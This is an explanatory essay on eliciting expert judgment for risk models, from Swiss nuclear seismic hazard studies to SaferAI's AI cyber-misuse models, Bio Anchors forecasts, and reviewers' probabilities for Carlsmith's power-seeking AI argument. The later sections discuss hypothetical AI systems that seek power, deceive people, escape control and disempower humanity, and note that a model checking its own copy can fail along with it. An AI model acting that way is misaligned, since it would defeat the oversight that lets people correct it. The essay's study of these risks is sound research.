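- Earthquake sources: four teams of three experts each judged where earthquakes could happen and how often each size would occur.
- Ground motion: five experts judged how strongly an earthquake of a given size and distance would shake hard rock.
- Site response: four experts judged how the ground between that rock and each plant would change the shaking.

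Hazard analysts then combined the answers. Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake happens within 20 km of a plant once in 2,000 years and has a 10% chance of shaking the rock at more than 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). The annual chance of that much shaking in the rock is one in 20,000. If the soil makes shaking 50% stronger, 0.2 g in the rock is enough to produce 0.3 g at the surface. If the earthquake has a 25% chance of exceeding 0.2 g in the rock, the annual chance of exceeding 0.3 g at the surface is one in 8,000. The analysts therefore needed the site experts' answer to know which of the ground-motion experts' probabilities to use.

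Each expert or team expressed uncertainty with a logic tree, whose branches are competing models with weights. Even before counting those branches, four source teams, five ground-motion experts and four site experts make 80 combinations. The resulting estimates ranged very widely, and their average was well above what the plants had assumed before.

A few of these combinations can account for most of the average. Suppose 76 of the 80 put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at one in 100,000, and four put it at one in 1,000. The average is about one in 17,000, nearly six times the typical answer, and 84% of it comes from the four. All four could come from pairing one source team with one ground-motion expert, even though the team and the expert never had to defend that pairing to each other.

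Some of the width came from how the project combined the groups' work. It asked the ground-motion experts about shaking on very hard rock, to give the site experts a common starting point. Most of the available recordings came from softer rock, and adjusting for this added uncertainty. The scatter in those recordings also included differences between recording locations. The site experts then added their own uncertainty about the ground under the plants, so the calculation partly counted the same uncertainty twice, even if each group did its job well.

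### The dispute and the refinement

In 2005, Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, published a critique arguing that the procedure accumulated uncertainty from step to step and gave results that did not fit Switzerland's earthquake record. Several people who had worked on PEGASOS replied that his comparisons were wrong. Earthquake records cannot easily settle this kind of dispute, because shaking that occurs at a site once in 10,000 years on average has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand years of records.

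The operators would have to pay for any reinforcement and the scientists had built the models, so both had a stake in the result. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), says that the earth scientists worked completely independently of the sponsors. This protected the results from the operators' interests, but it also separated the risk analysts, who had to use the results, from the people producing them.

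Nagra's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004) includes a volume that summarizes each site-response expert's judgments separately, under the expert's name. This let readers see which assumption led to which figure, and it let the plants' operators work out where new measurements would help most.

The operators' association, swissnuclear, then paid for the PEGASOS Refinement Project, also at Level 4. The project kept the three groups at the same size and added a fourth, which worked out example earthquakes for engineers to use. According to the Swiss regulator's report (ENSI, 2016), it aimed to use new data and methods and to answer some of the regulator's comments on the original study. The experts started in September 2008. Renault, writing while the project was under way, expected it to finish in 2012, but swissnuclear submitted the summary report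 in December 2013. The ground-motion experts estimated scatter from repeated recordings at single stations, which removed much of the double counting. Overall, the estimated hazard fell.

swissnuclear (2013) had wanted results that would be stable and last a long time. But in ENSI's *PEGASOS* the regulator judged only the work on ground motion and site response to be well founded. It found that the project had not examined earthquake sources in enough detail, and that people had noticed late how much the changes to the source models affected the result. The regulator replaced that part with a model from the Swiss Seismological Service and set the official hazard from the mixture.

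It was sensible to refine the part that was most uncertain in 2004. But once specialists narrow the largest uncertainty, another part of the chain may matter most, so organisers need to recalculate the whole chain during the work, not only at the end. Because the parts were separate, the regulator could at least replace one without discarding the other two.

### A probability tree for cancer risk

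A smaller example involves more distant fields. Regulators often have to estimate the cancer risk from a low dose of a chemical when the only clear evidence comes from animals given very high doses. In a pilot study on formaldehyde, *Expert Scientific Judgment and Cancer Risk Assessment* (Hawkins and Graham, 1988), experts judged one step of this argument, whether the dose that reaches the cells stays in proportion to the dose the animal receives.

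*Use of Probabilistic Expert Judgment in Uncertainty Analysis of Carcinogenic Potency* (Evans et al., 1994) covered the whole argument about the cancer risk from chloroform in drinking water. A panel of science-policy specialists picked experts in cancer biology, in how the body absorbs and breaks down chemicals, and in the mathematics of dose and response. At a workshop, the experts reviewed the data, trained in giving probabilities, and together built one probability tree based on theories of how chemicals cause cancer. They then gave probabilities for its branches.

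The experts agreed on the tree but reached very different conclusions. Some found essentially no risk from water with 100 parts of chloroform per billion, while others gave some probability to risks large enough for regulators to act on. The tree also showed that the estimated human risk was much lower when based on liver tumours in animals than when based on kidney tumours. A simple vote on whether chloroform was dangerous would have revealed the same disagreement but not where to look for evidence.

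Building the tree together also avoided the problem that PEGASOS had between its groups, because all three kinds of specialist had to agree on what each branch meant before anyone assigned it a probability. But this was one workshop on one chemical, and it could not show whether the resulting probabilities were accurate.

### Trees for AI systems

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), proposes fault trees and event trees for AI. Its survey of published AI risk estimates found that they tend to neglect dependencies between events, and that most work either describes scenarios or estimates quantities without combining the two. The paper also notes that engineers can draw a reactor's fault tree from its plans because they designed its parts, whereas developers train an AI model and have no such plan of its inner workings.

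A fault tree for an AI model's behaviour would therefore contain guesses where Rasmussen's team had failure rates for valves. Fault trees are better suited to the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, access controls and shutdown procedures, because people designed those and can test them. Common causes of failure would be a serious problem here too. If a company uses one copy of a model to do a task and another copy to check it, a flaw in the model could make both fail, as the contaminated fuel did with the two generators.

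Someone must also check that the panels' judgments fit together. NRC guidance on eliciting expert judgment distinguishes specialists, who know one issue in depth, from generalists, who understand the whole problem, and from normative experts, who know how to elicit and combine probabilities. A divided review of Carlsmith's argument would need all three. A generalist, for example, could check that the panels on premises 4 and 5 had the same kind of damage in mind.

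## Elicited step-by-step models of AI misuse

Touzet and colleagues' survey of fault trees was one of three papers that SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published in December 2025. Another, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to estimate how much damage people could do each year by misusing AI. As in the nuclear studies, analysts split a bad outcome into steps and ask specialists about each one. They also link the specialists' answers to AI systems' scores on standard tests, so they can update the estimate when a more capable system appears.

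### SaferAI's method

1. The analysts choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations. The analysts drop the implausible ones and favour those that are common or that AI seems likely to change.
2. They split the annual damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They split the probability of success again, into steps that must all succeed.
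3. They estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and published statistics, and a specialist reviews the figures.
4. They match each factor to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Experts consider about five of these tasks for each factor. For each task, they estimate what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten.
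6. The analysts turn each expert's answers into probability distributions and use them to simulate the total damage.

The invented figures below show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success (three steps) | 50% × 40% × 60% = 12% | 60% × 50% × 70% = 21% | 1.75 |
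| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Damage per year | $120 million | $454 million | 3.8 |

Annual damage almost quadruples, although no single factor doubles. A forecaster who looked only at the probability of success would miss more than half of the increase.

The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For other quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose average is

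(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If the minimum is 10, the most likely value 20 and the maximum 60, the average is 25. The simulation works much like the one in NUREG-1150, except that each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions.

The analysts also have to decide how finely to split the steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. But an expert can use past results to estimate how often a certain kind of group breaks into a network, without knowing how each break-in happened. A finer model has to list the routes into the network and will miss some. Experts judging the parts may also have different routes in mind, so that the combined figure describes no real attack. SaferAI's analysts therefore leave a step whole when they have data on its outcome but not on how it happens.

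The analysts tested their review process by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. He suggested 60% for a step they had raised from 50% to 85%. But they had warned him that some values might be false, and he called another altered figure only "a little high". The published log covers only the falsified figures, so readers can't tell whether he also objected to genuine ones.

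### Nine experts and one ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them, ransomware attacks by a small criminal group on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel and nine accepted, so the panel was a convenience sample.

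The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion between its two rounds. The risk model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert made about 50 estimates per round. IDEA requires four answers per estimate, so each expert gave about 200 numbers per round and also wrote out their reasons. Such a study takes weeks or months of part-time work.

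This procedure splits the argument into premises but does not divide them among specialists. The same nine people judged the technical steps, the number of criminals who would take part and the damage per attack, although the last two also involve criminology and economics. SaferAI kept one panel because estimating some factors helps in estimating others. A single panel also avoids the mismatches between panels that Gordon and Helmer found in 1964.

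The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart probability estimates can be. Another possible reason is that these experts knew the technical steps better than the economics of crime, but the study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

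The experts also differed in how much they widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's. Being far from the group is a reason to be less certain. The researchers measured this tendency with a correlation that is 1 if an expert's ranges always widen with distance from the group and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because a confident outlier may be right.

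Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a factor a third of its estimated value without AI, apparently overlooking that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as if the AI system's capability made no difference.

### What the cyber models estimated

SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The best scores the analysts used, from October 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

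With AI systems at that level, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. Damage rose again for a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest tasks in the sample. None of the four factors was the main cause across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. SaferAI also paired scenarios to see whether AI would help criminals move on to larger, better-defended companies, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware.

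Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This is probably in part a side effect of the method. Language models playing the role of experts supplied the with-AI estimates for every scenario except the one that the nine experts judged. The models sometimes argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. In the PERT example above, a best guess of 20 with a range of 10 to 60 gives an average of 25. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but gives a range of 15 to 25, the average drops to 20 and damage appears to fall by a fifth.

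In the one scenario that both groups judged, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage, so the other eight estimates may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The researchers published the figures so that critics could identify which numbers they disagree with.

### A network for judging thresholds

AI companies' safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a system can, for example, give attackers "meaningful" help, but few of them put a number on it. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, but a later version dropped it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest starting from these policies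 and building a Bayesian network whose final node gives the probability that a threshold has been crossed.

Their example is phishing. The network combines attackers' abilities, such as how well AI writes, with defences, such as email filters, to estimate the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. In one study they collected as evidence, people clicked on 54% of the messages from a fully automated system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. A language model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If every company had such a filter and both figures held in practice, only about 1.5% of the automated messages would succeed (2.75% × 54%). If one company in ten had it, about 49% would. The network therefore needs a node for how widely companies use the filters, which neither result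 provides.

SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. They can give the overall probability that an attack succeeds, but unlike a full network, they can't give the probability of one step given another or infer the likely causes of an observed attack. Each step either succeeds or fails, and Jackson and colleagues note that this leaves out partial success, such as a break-in that works but leaves evidence behind.

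The Berkeley network is only an illustration, however. The researchers did not elicit probabilities for it or calculate a total, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI has tried to do this by asking about the hardest task an AI system can solve, and an expert panel could use that question to fill in some of the Berkeley network's nodes.

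### Dependence, missing scenarios and false precision

Members of both groups later worked together on a workshop with 22 experts. Their report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), says that most current risk models assume their factors are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

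SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between estimates. Experts judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation uses a single expert's answers, which preserves any general optimism or pessimism. But the simulation still draws that expert's values for different factors separately. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the expert thinks each has either a 40% or a 60% chance of success, with both equally likely, depending on how useful AI turns out to be. With separate draws, the average probability that the attack succeeds is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and all five values are 60% in only one run in 32. If AI is equally useful at every step, the average is 4.4%, and all five values are 60% in half of the runs. Assuming independence therefore understates both the average and the chance of a very bad result.

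Any list of scenarios is also incomplete. Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. SaferAI's totals may not be lower bounds, because its models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities and that companies adopt no new defences in response, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

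Participants also doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data available, and warned that detail can create a false sense of accuracy. Errors in the same direction still compound. If each of the six inputs in the invented example above is 20% too high, the total is about three times what it should be.

One remedy is to build several risk models with different structures and compare them, as climate scientists do. According to Jackson and colleagues, two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that agreement may matter more than the totals. The agreement is weaker evidence if the models share benchmarks and experts, because they can also share mistakes.

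### Checking one component at a time

Modelers can check flood models against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime the records are poor, because victims often keep attacks quiet and databases of software flaws rarely indicate whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, it will also become harder to measure what they could do without it.

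The workshop report therefore proposes validating parts of a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, researchers randomly choose who gets access to an AI system and compare how well people do on a task with and without it. They can then check the experts' figure for one factor against the result before anyone uses the result to update the model. SaferAI plans to register predictions for such studies in advance, so that it cannot adjust them after seeing the results.

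Detecting small effects would require large studies. If experts predict that AI raises the success rate on a step from 50% to 60%, a study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 30% to 60%, about 40 per group would be enough. It would therefore make sense to start with factors where the experts expect large changes. Uplift studies also measure only existing AI systems, and no one can run a realistic one on state intelligence services.

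Some factors are easier to check outside the laboratory. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks of a certain type per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track such attacks to notice. But AI and criminal practice are both changing, so a rise would not prove that AI had caused it. The absence of a rise would count more clearly against the model.

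Even if each factor were tested separately and found accurate, the total could still be wrong. In the five-step example, the average for each step is correct, and the error comes entirely from the link between the steps. Measuring that link would require an experiment that follows the same people through several steps.

Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the result most. This shows where better evidence would help, but a risk model can still be wrong even if its result barely changes. Workshop participants wanted analysts to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and to revise the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system.

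### When AI systems saturate the benchmark

When AI systems solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, its score no longer shows which system is more capable. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because AI systems still had room to improve on them. But the best Cybench score the analysts cite rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in October 2025.

Once AI systems can solve a benchmark's hardest task, the benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer track increases in risk. If experts estimated that a step would succeed 70% of the time with a system that could solve that task, every later system that solves it gets the same 70%, even if it can do much more and the real risk may be higher. The estimate may instead be too high if a system scores well because its developer trained it on the benchmark's tasks, since the system may lack the abilities its score is taken to show.

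A harder benchmark would restore the link, but the experts' answers apply only to the tasks they saw, so they would have to judge every factor again for the new tasks. For the ransomware model, that means about 50 more estimates from each expert per round.

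## Specialist reviews of long AI arguments

SaferAI fed its experts' numbers directly into a risk model. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had taken a looser approach in 2020 and 2021. It divided the question of when and how much AI might transform the world among its own researchers, who each consulted specialists. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Ajeya Cotra used that estimate to forecast when developers could train an AI system of similar ability. Tom Davidson asked whether such systems could make the economy grow ten times faster. Carlsmith's later argument about power-seeking AI drew on this work for its first premise.

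### Computing power in the brain

Carlsmith's academic background is in philosophy, so he needed other people's knowledge for almost every step of *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thanks 33 named experts for conversations, 25 of them in neuroscience. Six more neuroscientists commented on a late draft. He published notes on the conversations, with the experts' approval, so readers can check which claims came from whom.

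He measured computing power in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, sets out the method to which he gave the most weight:

1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
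3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes about 1 to 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

Carlsmith formed these probabilities himself after the conversations, and he wrote that several of the experts he spoke to were sceptical of the range. He also warned that the people he reached probably leaned towards low estimates, partly because he found some of them through one another and through his own professional network. Thirty-three conversations with people chosen this way can catch factual errors, but they can't show what neuroscientists as a whole believe.

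The estimate also covers less than a forecaster needs to know. Carlsmith compared it to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. The count doesn't show the smallest number that would work. If AI systems can manage with less than the estimate, a forecaster who treats it as a minimum will predict a date that is too late.

### The biological anchors forecast

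Cotra's 2020 report, known as *Biological Anchors*, estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using several comparisons with biology (the "anchors"). It also estimates how fast the computing power available for training will grow, based on chip prices, company spending, and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers get the same result with less computing. The forecast date is when the available computing power reaches the amount needed. Cotra's median was about 2050.

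Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these parts with what happened up to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she roughly predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large mistake was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when later measurements showed about 200%. Overall, she and Davidson, whose 2023 model extended hers, expected the effective computing power behind the best AI systems to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

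That mistake adds about 10 years if the rates stay constant and the gap to close is a factor of 10¹², roughly the distance in Cotra's model. The gap takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone raises the rate from 3.6 to 8.3 and cuts the time to 13 years, so that component accounts for most of the difference.

Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. The computing needed to match the oldest system had halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate further, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system that nobody had trained. Later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that this kind of image recognition was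 an easy task.

Machine learning researchers had reviewed the report, but Cotra had already identified its weak point herself when she wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on the other three main components. Most critics focused instead on the anchors, the strangest part of the report. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted her admission, but only as an aside to a different objection. Two years later, with two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also objected that she had entered key rates as single numbers. If she had used distributions, a routine sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The model gave a probability of 10% or less to dates as early as those many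 forecasters now expect, and distributions might have raised it.

A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects to the model's method as a whole, not just to one number. One anchor adds up the computation done by all animals over the course of evolution, and nematode worms account for more than 90% of the total. The reply argues that a method that produces such a figure no longer measures anything relevant to its subject, and that averaging this anchor with others hides the problem. Astral Codex Ten had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

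The disagreement is hard to settle because people can check only half the model. There are five years of records on spending, prices and efficiency, but nobody will know how much computing power transformative AI takes until someone builds it. The model also gives its users a lot of freedom in choosing values. One early reader changed the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones that seemed more accurate and got a median of about 2030. A critic responded that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the date probably comes from the forecaster's intuition. The early reader's values look better now, but that doesn't answer the critic's objection.

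Davidson's 2023 version, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research, moved the date to the early 2040s. John Crox reran it in 2025 with newer data and got 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, which describes a rerun of this kind, defines the milestone as AI systems able to automate the whole economy.

### Economists on explosive growth

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, and gave it about an 80% chance by 2100. Economists could have ruled out her forecast if they had strong reasons to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that they had no strong reasons to expect this.

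His main argument is that AI could restart an old feedback loop. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been steady since. If AI systems could replace workers in almost every job, including research, higher output would again lead to more ideas, this time by supporting more AI systems, and growth could speed up.

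Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows.

That post also cites Cotra's 80% as the chance of human-level AI, and notes that the definitions differ slightly between reports. Cotra's definition already includes the leap in growth, so a reader who multiplied the 80% by Davidson's one-third to get about 27% would count the doubt about growth twice.

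Davidson had to decide how much weight to give growth economists, who disagreed with him. In the most thorough survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year up to 2100. He discounted this because the respondents rated their own expertise on the question at only 6 out of 10 on average, saw data only from 1900 onwards, and weren't asked about AI or very unlikely outcomes. Those criticisms are fair, but they also mean that he had no panel of specialists who had considered his premise and estimated its probability.

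Economists including Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell reviewed Davidson's drafts. The review by Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written on AI and growth, shows what a specialist can add. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a very uncertain ancient figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The rise of about three percentage points is well established, but it is weak support for a further rise of 27. Growth of 30% would also make people about 700 times richer in 25 years.

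Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he was less inclined to rely on it. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss the possibility of 3% growth.

Jones and Davidson's longest dispute was about bottlenecks. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Jones's example was a combine harvester that brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, in a country where farming has fallen from half of output to a couple of percent. If AI does some tasks perfectly, the tasks it can't do will hold growth back. Jones calculated that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold rise.

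They were using the same type of formula. Suppose half of all tasks have productivity A and the other half have productivity B:

Output = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how badly one kind of task substitutes for the other. If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. As A grows without limit, the first term goes to zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Davidson took ρ as −0.5, which gives 0.5^(−2), or 4. To get Jones's 1.5, ρ would have to be about −1.7. This turned a vague disagreement about whether bottlenecks matter into one about the value of ρ, which economists can try to measure.

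Their exchange also moved into other fields. Davidson suggested that AI could raise world income a hundredfold if everyone lived as people with $1 million a year do now. Jones answered that this was a claim about why poor countries stay poor. Development economists usually explain that by corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and Jones said Davidson had not shown how AI would fix those. Jones also expected displaced workers and owners to block change. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays, but expected that regions allowing automation would outgrow the rest.

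By the end, both thought 30% growth more plausible for a decade than for a century. It is harder to tell which objections changed the reports, because the exchange records Davidson's concessions but no edit to the text or new probability, and the acknowledgements name reviewers without connecting them to particular changes. Jones called 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a probability, so nobody could include his judgment in Davidson's multiplication.

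### Twelve reviews of the whole chain

The reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 argument did give probabilities for its six premises. The table lists the percentages from the twelve who let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews. Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe ones harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
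|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
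| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous academic | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The reviewers disagreed least about incentives. Everyone who answered that question except Thorstad gave between 50% and 90%. Most of the other disagreement was about the first, third and fifth premises. Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel got low totals partly because they expected APS systems to take longer. Wallace also suspected that people would have to understand AI systems' goals well before they could build APS systems, which would make dangerous ones rarer.

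On the third premise, Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and doubted the analogy with human evolution. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. His estimates of 0.1% for this premise and 0.5% for the fifth explain most of the difference between his total and everyone else's. He remained skeptical in his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, where he argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis supports a version strong enough for the argument.

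Reviewers' answers to the fifth premise, that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, covered almost the whole scale. These depended heavily on what they expected from "warning shots", smaller failures that alarm people into acting. Kokotajlo listed many ways the world might never get a useful one. Soares thought few systems would be capable enough to cause a huge failure yet weak enough for people to stop. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI systems improved very suddenly or many of them kept up the same deception for a long time.

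None of the premises is specifically about warning shots. The engineer put optimism about them into the fourth premise, at 10%, and then gave the fifth 90%. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth and gave the fifth 20%. The chance that both premises hold is similar in the two reviews, 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner, even though the estimates for each premise differ widely. Nanda recommended making warning shots a separate variable. Had Carlsmith done so, it would have been clear that the two reviews largely agreed.

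The 95% estimate for the sixth premise seems less secure once reviewers consider what the AI systems might want. Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50% because he thought systems that escaped control would probably have values only slightly wrong, and possibly better than ours. Tarsney thought that in some of these futures people ought to have handed over power and failed to. According to the published summary, the academic's figure of far below 0.1% may come from misreading the question.

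Four of the reviewers, Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace, are academic philosophers, and several others work on AI. An academic economist who studies AI also sent a review but did not want it published in this form, so none of the published reviews of the second premise, about commercial incentives, comes from a specialist in incentives. The reviewers' agreement on that premise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All of them had also read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own. That may be why four reviewers repeated his 80% for incentives and Aschenbrenner repeated his answers to three premises in a row, though they may have agreed with him.

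In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland suggested that listing steps towards catastrophe might bias reviewers as well as Carlsmith, so his objection to the list applies to these answers too. Carlsmith published replies to many of the reviews.

### Superforecasters answer the same questions

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, asked the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the argument to superforecasters. FTX collapsed that year, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding. Twenty-one superforecasters, some with expertise in AI, independently answered nearly the same survey. In a new question about the multiple-stage fallacy, they also said whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

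Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge each other. Other superforecasters added their judgments at this stage. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for final changes and took the median of everyone's last answer.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
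| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave the whole argument a lower probability than Carlsmith did, but they gave higher probabilities to its first three premises. They expected powerful systems that are hard to make safe, but they also expected people to contain them.

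Another project, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives indirect evidence about the reasons for this pattern. It brought together people worried about AI risk and sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the questions that mattered most to the worried group were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would be seen seeking power in harmful ways. Those are doubts about the fourth and fifth premises. Progress on alignment research, or the lack of it, would do little to change the mind of a sceptic who already thinks alignment is hard.

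The project also found that the two groups disagreed less about the more distant future. The time period may explain some of the gap with Carlsmith too. When asked about a longer one, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, half the 80% they gave the first premise. Both answers can be right because APS systems and AGI are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap.

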